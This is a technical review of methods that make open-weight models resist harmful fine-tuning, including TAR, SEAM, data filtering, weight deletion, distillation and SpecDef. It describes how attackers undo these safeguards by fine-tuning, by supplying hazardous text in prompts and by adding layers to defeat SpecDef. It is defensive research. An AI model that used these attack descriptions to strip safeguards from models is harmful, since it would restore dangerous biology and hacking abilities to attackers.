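SOPHON also works on diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. Deng and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and blocked it from generating celebrity faces by training it to predict no noise in pictures of faces. After 20 passes over face pictures, the protected model's error in predicting the noise was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a new network. Its error on CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.478 to 0.500. Deng and colleagues did not report longer attacks on this model.

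### TAR: large language models

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the approach to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights. When they tried to maximise the attacker's loss, as MLAC does, training made the loss very high for the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss soon fell again. Their method, TAR, instead maximises entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. The maximum for this model is the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size of 128,256, or 11.76, which it reaches when it gives every entry the same probability and so is purely guessing. TAR trains the model to stay close to this maximum throughout the simulated attack.

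In the first phase of training, the developer installs an ordinary safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text. In the second, the developer trains the model for 750 rounds against simulated attacks of 64 steps each. The developer can measure the result at intermediate steps as well as at the end, so one attack can stand in for many of different lengths. Another term in the loss keeps activations on harmless text close to what they were. Without the first phase, the model answered 47.3% of hazardous biology questions correctly at release, compared with 28.1% for full TAR. Without the second, it answered an average of 61.6% correctly after attacks, compared with 35.2%.

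The questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge used as a proxy for knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Random guessing scores 25%. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology safeguard and 24 on each of the others, with a default length of 500 steps. Of the conventional safeguards they compared, LLMU, an unlearning method, performed best after the attacks.

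| Subject and model | General knowledge at release | Hazardous knowledge at release | Hazardous knowledge after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, no defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology, LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| Biology, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry, no defence | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry, LLMU | 67.0% | 30.1% | 44.3% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
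| Cybersecurity, no defence | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, LLMU | 66.1% | 27.6% | 41.3% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

With this protection, legitimate users get a model that scores about 11 points lower on general knowledge, a far larger loss than with the image methods on easy data. A TAR model can still learn harmless subjects. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised the biology-safeguarded model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, and its hazardous biology score only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, users have to keep hazardous text out of their training data, because a TAR model loses general ability when it resists an attack.

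The last column is an average, but a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against lightweight fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the model, and against some learning rates outside the range they had simulated. One two-stage attack on an earlier version of TAR restored the model's score on hazardous biology knowledge to 58.7%. After they added a short form of that attack to the simulations, the score fell to 29.7%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses, but it also means that the protection depends heavily on which attacks the developer thought of.

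They later corrected two mistakes. Their supposedly harmless training data contained hazardous material, and a software bug had made the test attacks present data to the model in orders already used in its training. After both fixes, the model's resistance held for 500 steps in nearly all the attacks, but at 1,000 steps it depended on the order of the data.

TAR helped much less with refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. Before any attack, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary one (31.4% compared with 14.7%) and scored lower on a conversation test (6.3 compared with 8.1).

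Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted the two earlier methods to Llama. Their version of MLAC lowered general knowledge to 49.1% in the biology test and still let hazardous knowledge return to 50.6%. Their version of SOPHON left general knowledge at 27.2%, which makes the model useless. Because a competing team made these adaptations, they are weak evidence against the original designs, but they suggest that results on small networks don't carry over easily to models like Llama.

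### Turning harmful representations into noise

RepNoise, which *Representation Noising* (2024) introduced, simulates no attack. It tries to remove the internal information that an attacker's training would build on. As *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains, its loss has three parts. One preserves the model's performance on harmless tasks, one makes it worse at predicting harmful text, and one pushes its activations on harmful text towards random noise. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, write losses of this kind in roughly the following form:

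L = L_align − β · L_harm + α · (distance between harmful activations and noise)

L_align covers both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which non-transferable learning uses to push two sets of features apart and RepNoise uses to pull one set towards noise. If the activations carry no information about a harmful text, gradients computed from them should be of little use to the attacker.

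RepNoise applies the second part of the loss layer by layer, and in tests it was less effective without this. Its effectiveness also depended heavily on the number of harmful examples. More surprisingly, running the defence for more passes over the data produced a model that was easy to attack, so a developer can't strengthen RepNoise just by training for longer.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) suggest in *Self-Destructive Language Models* why RepNoise is weak against stronger attacks. They plotted the gradients from harmful and harmless data and found that RepNoise scattered the harmful ones without separating them clearly from the harmless ones. Over many batches, the combined harmful gradient still resembled a harmless one, so an attacker with more data or a higher learning rate could make progress without damaging the model.

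### Making harmful training ruin the model

Their own method, SEAM, lets the attacker's training go ahead but tries to make it destroy the model's general ability. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. SEAM adds their cosine similarity to the loss:

L_sd = cos(g_h, g_b) = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Take a model with two weights, where g_h = (3, 4) and g_b = (4, 3). The cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. An attack step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the harmful loss by about 0.25 and the harmless loss by about 0.24, so the model improves at both tasks. If SEAM has reversed g_b to (−4, −3), the cosine is −0.96, and the same step raises the harmless loss by about 0.24.

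One or two such steps do little damage, so SEAM also makes the attack longer. The full loss is

L = L_unlearn + L_refuse + 0.01 · L_sd

The first term raises the loss on harmful answers, so the attacker needs more steps to reach the goal. The second term trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and without it the released model did little better than guessing. Minimising L_sd exactly would require the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights. Wang, Zhu and Wang instead estimate the Hessian's effect by recomputing the gradients at slightly shifted weights.

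They tested SEAM mainly on Llama-2-7B. Before any attack, SEAM lowered general ability by less than a point on average, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as the original. In one experiment, they trained the defence on seven categories of harmful request and attacked with the other seven. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score for the model's answers, and general ability is the model's average score on four standard tests.

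| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, no defence | Ability, no defence | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Lowest | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Second | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| Third | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Fourth | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Highest | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The defence worked as intended against the stronger attacks, which ruined the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% and its ability exceeds 30%. In their main set of attacks, where the defence's training had covered all the categories, no attack compromised the model. In the experiment above, the weakest attack narrowly did, but the resulting model was far less harmful than the undefended one.

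The model can resist retraining without self-destructing. When a fifth of the attacker's data was harmful and the rest harmless, harmfulness reached 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model, but general ability stayed at 50.8%. Since the model remained intact, most of the resistance must have come from the unlearning and refusal terms. Wang, Zhu and Wang tried a few attacks adapted to SEAM, including one that trains on a harmless task at the same time, and report that SEAM resisted them. They leave it to later research to study attacks that aim to restore a specific harmful ability while preserving the rest.

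### Cheaper and longer simulations

Most newer methods are variations on these designs. CTRAP combines the simulated attack with self-destruction by simulating one harmful training step and training the resulting copy to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. AntiDote replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a second network that generates harmful add-on modules, and trains the model to stay safe when they are attached.

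PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), tackles the cost of long simulations. TAR runs a new simulated attack for every update of the model. PATCHER runs a 300-step attack once, records the total change in the weights as an "attack vector" δ, and reuses it for the next 1,000 updates. Each update trains the model to give safe answers both as it is and with δ added:

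L = ½ · L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ · L_safe(θ)

The loss has no term that training pushes up without limit, so it needs no cap. In the inventors' comparison, PATCHER took 2.25 hours, TAR 2.5 hours and ordinary safety training one hour.

PATCHER was tested on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. After an attack with data from the collection PATCHER trained on, the model complied with 18.2% of harmful requests in one standard test, compared with 56.0% after ordinary safety training. When the attack data came from another collection, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%, so most of the benefit disappeared. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Simulating only 50 steps gave little protection. Results improved quickly up to 300 steps and more slowly after that.

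### What the designs assume about the attacker

All these methods need examples of the restricted task, so the developer must know in advance what to block and must collect the data. The attacker may use different data. Deng and colleagues split each restricted collection in half, one half for the defence and one for the attack, which makes the two as similar as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues did include attacks using biology texts that their defence had never seen, but for chemistry and cybersecurity they could not find a separate collection of equal quality.

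The simulations also assume ordinary fine-tuning, mostly with Adam or a similar optimizer and a limited range of settings. RepNoise and SEAM don't simulate a sequence of steps, but they rely on other assumptions. RepNoise assumes that the attacker can't rebuild useful activations quickly. SEAM assumes that the two gradients stay opposed as the weights move away from their released values, although it trains the gradients to be opposed only near those values.

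The assumed length of the attack is easiest to compare.

| Method | Steps the developer simulates | Steps in the authors' tests |
|---|---|---|
| MLAC | 16 | up to 1,000 |
| SOPHON | 50 | 4,000 to 20,000 |
| TAR | 64 | usually 500, sometimes 1,000 |
| SEAM | none | 250 by default |
| PATCHER | 300 | 2,000 by default |

Protection can outlast the simulated attack, and in MLAC's case it lasted about 60 times as long. Longer simulations help too. When Tamirisa and colleagues increased the simulated attack from 8 steps to 64, the attacker's loss stayed high for longer.

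Zloczower and colleagues think this approach is inherently limited. They reviewed fifteen defences, including all of those above except SOPHON and PATCHER, and concluded that each assumes a limited model of the attacker, based on a small change to the weights, a short simulated attack, the activations present at release, or a trained link between harmful and harmless behaviour. When they tested six of the fifteen, longer training left the model more harmful than at release in every run. The developer has to decide how long an attack to prepare for before releasing the weights, and an attacker can then train for longer than that.

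## Leaving the ability out of the model

SOPHON, TAR and similar methods start from a model that already has most of the ability needed for the restricted task, and try to stop an attacker from using it. The alternative is to keep the model from ever learning the relevant material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to knowledge related to biological weapons by removing the relevant text before training begins. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject rather than restore a suppressed ability.

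The assumption behind this argument is that fine-tuning changes a model's behavior much more easily than its abilities. O'Brien and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive them. Developers install most safeguards by fine-tuning, so most may be wrappers.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested the idea with small language models of 100 million weights. They trained one model on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) each of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. Judging by its behaviour, it no longer knew Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean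 text, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to match the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only model. The researchers found the same result when they tried to remove multiplication and division.

Two models can give nearly identical answers while one is far easier to retrain because of what it once learned. Researchers therefore use a model that was never trained on the restricted data as their standard for successful removal. This standard is lower than the one Henderson and colleagues set, which requires the protected model to be no more useful to an attacker than an untrained network. A model never trained on text about dangerous viruses has still learned English and general science, and both make it easier to train the model on that subject later.

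### Filtering the training text

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove specialist knowledge that might help someone build a biological weapon while keeping the rest of biology. A modern training collection has hundreds of millions of documents, too many to check carefully one by one, so their pipeline begins with a check that takes very little compute.

1. A large language model goes through 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and lists their key terms. This list is the blocklist.
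2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the collection, which clears about 92% without further checks.
3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 examples, including hazardous and ordinary biology texts that experts had labelled.
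4. Documents above a chosen probability are out, and the others go back into the collection.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that training the language model took.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion formed a separate phase with more instructional and specialist text. Their "strong" filter skips the classifier and discards everything the blocklist catches, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. Their "weak" filter is identical in the main phase but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Both filters remove a good deal of harmless text, because the researchers preferred that to missing hazardous documents.

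They found no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology. TAR, by comparison, lowered Llama's general knowledge score by about 11 points.

To measure hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues began with the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous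 text, lowered the score further.

Filtering did much better once the attacks began. The researchers fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, which took about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as models with circuit breaking alone. The researchers left TAR out of the comparison because they considered it too computationally demanding and delicate to run. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Customers who fine-tune a filtered model for honest reasons are therefore less likely to remove its safeguard by accident.

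The test ended at 10,000 steps, so the filter may hold for longer against this attack, though it may fail sooner against a better one. O'Brien and colleagues ran four fine-tuning attacks on each model, all with the same learning rate, and reported the average, whereas a real attacker would keep the best result. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, so an attacker could try many more settings.

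The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and mixed the rewritten versions into the last phase of training. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the model's score on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

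### Storing the knowledge in weights the developer can delete

How well a filter works depends on how accurately it labels documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer can discard the harmless documents along with the hazardous ones or let more hazardous text through. A filter that classifies whole documents will also miss hazardous passages inside otherwise harmless ones.

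Shilov and colleagues keep the hazardous text in the training data and control where the model stores what it learns from that text. Before training, they reserve a small part of every layer for the restricted subject. How they then train on each piece of text depends on what the developer knows about it.

| Training text | What the developer does | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as restricted | Sets the gradients of all other weights to zero | Reserved weights only |
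| Labelled as harmless | Switches the reserved weights off while the model reads | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Nothing | Both |

The training described in the second row teaches the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which should remove the restricted knowledge.

The advantage over filtering comes from the third row. Once the reserved weights hold most of the model's knowledge of a subject, training on an unlabelled text about that subject mostly changes those same weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the restricted subject. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled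 material had leaked into the rest of the network. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. The leak also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, although even the largest is tiny.

The more realistic experiment used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights, and biology was the restricted subject. The researchers compared their method with two filters, one that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Among models that performed equally well on other topics, theirs performed worst on biology. Their method needed 5% to 6% more computing than ordinary training to reach the same performance on those other topics.

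They then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model with no restriction. Their own model and the strictly filtered one needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology, and the other filtered model needed 325. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that edits a trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge, needed only 50 steps and 13 million tokens.

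These numbers fit the idea that an attacker must teach a missing ability from scratch. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. To restore the biology ability, the attacker had to supply about two-thirds as much biology text as the unrestricted model was trained on. After RMU, about a tenth of that training text was enough.

The model with deleted weights may have resisted relearning partly because it was slightly worse at everything, and a worse model may also learn more slowly. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general ability, its relearning curve eventually met that of the weaker filter. They also point out that 4% is probably a larger share than truly dangerous material has in real training data, and that their models were too small for tests like WMDP. The method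 is commercially attractive because one training run produces two models. The developer can give the complete model to trusted users, such as medical researchers, and release the one with deleted weights to everyone else.

### Copying good behaviour into a new model

Both approaches have to begin before training, so they cannot help a developer whose trained model already has the unwanted ability. Lee and colleagues offer an alternative for such developers, based on their finding that a model that starts with random weights can learn another model's behaviour without acquiring its hidden abilities.

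The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method so that the model stops showing the restricted ability. Then, in a process called distillation, the developer trains a new network with random weights (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the first model (the teacher). If the restricted ability is Korean, the student may be given Korean text, but it learns to match the teacher's poor predictions of the next word and never trains on the correct words.

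Lee and colleagues tried three unlearning methods, alone and then with distillation. Distillation always slowed relearning of the lost ability, in some cases almost to the pace of a model trained on perfectly filtered data. It helped less when the unlearning had worked poorly. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher unlearned with RMU solved only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, an ability it was supposed to keep, and still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems. The teacher from the best method solved 80% and 1.3% respectively, and its student was much harder to retrain.

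Training a student from random weights is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the teacher's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of each teacher weight to remove. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. With α = 0, the weights don't change, and the restricted ability is as easy to restore as after ordinary unlearning. With α and β both at 1, the student starts from pure noise. With a higher α, the student takes more computing to repair but retains less of the restricted ability for an attacker to restore.

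At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Many developers already distil their large models into cheaper ones, so the unlearning step would add little to their costs. The experiments were small, however. O'Brien and colleagues note that the largest model had 500 million weights and that the attacks stopped at 500 steps.

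### Giving the model what it lacks

An attacker can give a model a missing fact without retraining it, by putting the fact in the prompt or letting the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asked with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect the same weakness in their own method.

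Circuit breaking helped when attackers supplied hazardous text, because it disrupts the model's handling of such text whatever its source. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even when the supplied text contained the answer. But fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking, and no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. That is convincing for their test, where one abstract contained the whole answer, but less so when the work lies in connecting many sources, which is a large part of what people now use language models for. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, accepts a million tokens at once (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*), enough for several long books. O'Brien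 and colleagues see the weakness as an advantage for models behind a service, since a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of hazardous knowledge for trusted users only.

Attackers can also obtain the missing text and train the model on it. Much of it is published science, and the collection that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attacks is available to researchers who apply for it. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that knowledge added by fine-tuning is less useful to a model than knowledge from its original training, so the attacker's model would be less capable than one originally trained on the text. Both groups recommend removal only as one layer of defense among several.

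Some abilities are also hard to leave out because they don't come from any particular set of documents. The details of a virus experiment appear in a limited number of papers, full of words that a blocklist can catch. But finding flaws in software draws on ordinary programming, which is everywhere in the training data and which the developer wants to keep. Lee and colleagues did remove one skill, multiplication, but they had generated the exercises themselves and knew which ones to leave out.

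### Hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Several leading developers say that they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Moonshot has since published a comparison for hacking. Its K3.1 Pro model adds much more training to an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, and became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as that training grew. In the fullest account, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data for a middle stage of training and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training rewards the successful attempts.

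Moonshot removed the security data from both stages, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained on all the data. In its test, a model tries to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and gets three attempts at each. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of the other models.

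| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, all data | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it prevented only about a sixth of the model's improvement over Kimi K3, which was already fairly capable. In a different test of exploit writing, NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K3 outperformed the open-weight model that had been the most capable at hacking as of June 2026.

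The result fits the view that skills are hard to filter out, but it isn't a full test of filtering. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on a model that could already write some exploits, and removed data only from the later stages of training, whereas *Deep Ignorance* removed its documents from the start. Most of the hacking ability presumably came from training that made the model better at programming, which Moonshot deliberately kept.

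Moonshot had a modest goal, which according to Maier was to keep open weights from extending the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. According to the company, the released model is still worse at this than closed models that came out three or more months earlier. Moonshot also sees a benefit for defenders, who can use an open model to audit old code that nobody has reviewed. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro would have ranked ahead of DeepSeek's open model if it had been trained on all the data, but the released version ranks behind it.

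Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November 2026 and has since done so. *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, Moonshot AI's download page for the model, lists 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot's scores are for the model as released, so they don't show how much fine-tuning on security tasks would recover the missing 9.5 points. Recovering them would probably take less fine-tuning than teaching biology to a model that had never read any, because K3.1 Pro already has most of the skill. Fine-tuning a model of this size requires a lot of hardware, which will deter some attackers. Others may see no need for it, because the model they can download already solves four out of five tasks.

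## The argument that released weights cannot be secured

Moonshot had to finalize K3.1 Pro's safeguards before it released the weights. An attacker can study the model for as long as they like, run any training procedure on it, and go back to a fresh copy after each failure. Moonshot can't see these attempts or recall the model. The attacker needs to succeed only once and can then upload the unlocked model for everyone else. Companies that keep a model on their own servers can defend it better because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), their monitoring and control make its flaws harder to find.

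The released model also has to work for people who ask it questions, and usually for people who fine-tune it, but fine-tuning can undo a safeguard. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that attackers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, or by editing particular directions in the model's internal activations.

This is a strong argument, but it doesn't prove that every barrier must fail. Someone who publishes an encrypted file also can't change it afterwards, and attackers can run any procedure on it, yet good encryption holds because every known attack takes too much computation. Unlike an encrypted file, which is useless without its key, a released model has to run for everyone who downloads it. The sceptics therefore need to show that this requirement keeps the computation needed for an attack low. Rosati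 and colleagues prove something similar for defences that slow down training, including one they designed.

### Slowing the attacker with curvature

Their defence uses the link between the curvature of the loss and the learning rate. Take a loss with two weights, u and v:

loss = ½(a·u² + b·v²)

A training step with learning rate η multiplies u by (1 − ηa) and v by (1 − ηb). If ηa exceeds 2, u grows at every step and training diverges, so the sharpest direction limits the learning rate for all the others. With a = 10, b = 1 and η = 0.1, v halves in seven steps. If a is raised to 1,000,000, the rate must stay below 0.000002, and at half that rate v takes about 693,000 steps to halve. An attacker who needs to change v can hardly make progress, even though the curvature along v is unchanged.

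There is a similar result for larger models. If the loss is bowl-shaped and its largest curvature is L, the best method that uses only gradients gets within ε of the minimum in about

√(2L · d² / ε) steps

where d is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. A hundred times the curvature means ten times as many steps. The formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, so an attacker may need fewer on an easier loss.

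Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to slow an attacker. A developer could try to increase d, but pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks. The developer could also try to trap the attacker in a bad local minimum, a point where every small change raises the loss. Such points are rare in deep networks and hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding random noise to the training steps.

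Curvature looks more promising because learning rates also have a practical minimum. Many language models stop learning below a rate of about 0.000001 because the updates are too small to have any numerical effect. If the curvature is high enough, any rate large enough to teach the model anything also makes training diverge.

The method, called SpecDef (for "spectral deformation"), raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Rosati and colleagues prove that a network's largest curvature is at least

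σ₁(θ) × a factor that depends on the neighbouring layers

where σ₁(θ) is the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix θ. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of θ by a number α, then inserts a new layer that divides by α in the same directions. In symbols, θ = UΣVᵀ becomes θ′ = U(TΣ)Vᵀ, followed by the new layer C = UT⁻¹Uᵀ, where T contains the multipliers. Since Cθ′ = θ, the outputs stay the same.

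A layer with one weight shows why training then fails. Suppose the layer multiplies its input by 2, and the input is 1. With α = 100,000, SpecDef changes the weight to 200,000 and adds a second layer with a weight of 0.00001, so the output is still 2. An attacker wants the output to be 1.9 and trains with a learning rate of 0.00001.

- With plain gradient descent on half the squared error, the gradient for the second weight is 0.1 × 200,000 = 20,000. One step moves that weight to about −0.2, and the output becomes about −40,000.
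- Adam rescales its steps so that each weight initially moves by about the learning rate. The second weight goes from 0.00001 to 0, and so does the output.
- With α = 1,000, the second weight is 0.001. The same Adam step changes it to 0.00099, and the output becomes 1.98, which is progress.

The defence therefore needs a multiplier of roughly one divided by the lowest rate at which the model still learns. Rosati and colleagues suggest starting with a multiplier of a million for language models, although much smaller values were sometimes enough.

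Their main test used Llama-3.1-8B after an unlearning method had suppressed its knowledge of hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the score on WMDP's biology questions above 60% in an average of 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. They then applied SpecDef with a multiplier of 10,000 to the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers. Every run at all five learning rates diverged, meaning that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. This took 10 to 13 steps on average, and the biology scores stayed at about 20%. Before any attack, even a multiplier of a billion changed the model's scores on general tests by no more than one point.

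Optimisers that take curvature into account did not overcome the defence. Training with Muon, the most successful of the three tested, still diverged at a multiplier of 100,000. But a multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because it makes the gradients larger without making training diverge. With a multiplier of 1,000 on gpt-oss-20b, harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate tested passed its target in about 16 steps, compared with 580 without the defence. However, the fine-tuning damaged general text prediction in at least one run.

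SpecDef also blocks fine-tuning for everyone, whatever the task. In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues presented an earlier version as a global lock on training. A lock of this kind suits a developer who wants to stop customers from accidentally removing safeguards, but it takes away one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

### Undoing it by adding layers

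As built, SpecDef has an obvious weakness. Nothing separates the stretched layer from the compensating layer, so an attacker can multiply the two matrices to recover the original. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this, but they didn't try to disguise the layers because they could prove that a general attack would work anyway.

One of the proof's two parts is a theorem that weight matrices are the only part of an ordinary network that gives unlimited control over curvature. The data can't, because inputs of length at most c contribute at most c·K to the curvature, where K depends only on the weights. Activation functions, the simple non-linear operations between layers, can't either if their slopes and second derivatives are bounded. A developer who wants to raise the curvature without limit therefore has to enlarge the singular values of some weight matrix, where an attacker can find them.

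The other theorem gives the cost of reducing those values. Let M be the largest singular value in any of the network's n weight matrices. By adding at most (k − 1)·n linear layers, the attacker can achieve

largest singular value ≤ M^(1/k)

without changing what the network computes. The attacker does this by turning SpecDef's own trick around. If one layer stretches its input by σ, two layers can do it in stages, by r and then by σ/r. The larger of these is smallest when r = √σ. With k layers, each stretches by σ^(1/k).

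The defender can raise M with almost no effort, and SpecDef takes less than 15 seconds to modify ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, but the attacker still has the advantage. If training works once the largest stretch is below some threshold s, the attacker needs only k ≥ log M / log s, so squaring M only doubles k.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with one stretched layer. The table gives the root of the multiplier after each attack and the number of steps the attacker then needed to reach at least 60%. With the undefended model, the attacker needed 80 steps.

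| Layers added | Multiplier 10⁵ | Multiplier 10⁶ | Multiplier 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000: diverges | 1,000,000: diverges | 1,000,000,000: diverges |
| 1 | 316: 130 steps | 1,000: diverges | 31,623: diverges |
| 2 | 46: 80 steps | 100: 100 steps | 1,000: diverges |
| 3 | 18: 30 steps | 32: 30 steps | 178: 30 steps |

The results fit the theorem. Training worked whenever the root was 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more. When the defender raised the multiplier from 10⁵ to 10⁹, the attacker needed two more layers.

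The attack takes more resources when the defender stretches the whole network, because moderate values in many layers multiply together. Rosati and colleagues measured this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chat model that does not answer harmful requests. Without SpecDef, ten steps of fine-tuning removed this safeguard. With SpecDef on all layers, the attacker had to enlarge the model by about 4 times for a multiplier of 10⁵, 6 times for 10⁶ and 10 times for 10⁷. These increases are relative to the protected model, which SpecDef had already enlarged from 360 million parameters to 876 million.

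The tenfold figure may be too high. In the same experiment, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the model grew to 4.99 billion parameters, both about 5.7 times the original. Each training step took 7.5 seconds, up from 2.7. If the increase in size grows with the logarithm of M, as the theorem implies, a fourfold increase at 10⁵ should become 5.6-fold at 10⁷. The attacker also needs the extra layers only during training, and can afterwards multiply adjacent linear layers back into one. For a model the size of K3.1 Pro, even a temporary fourfold increase would exclude many attackers, but for a small model it is a minor expense.

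### Which defences the theorems cover

The theorems assume a feed-forward network, in which data passes through the layers in order, with bounded inputs and well-behaved activation functions. Rosati and colleagues argue that the result extends to language models because attention, normalisation and the usual activation functions also have limited effects on curvature when the weights are fixed. This seems reasonable for today's models, but the researchers accept that the result might not hold for an unusual architecture.

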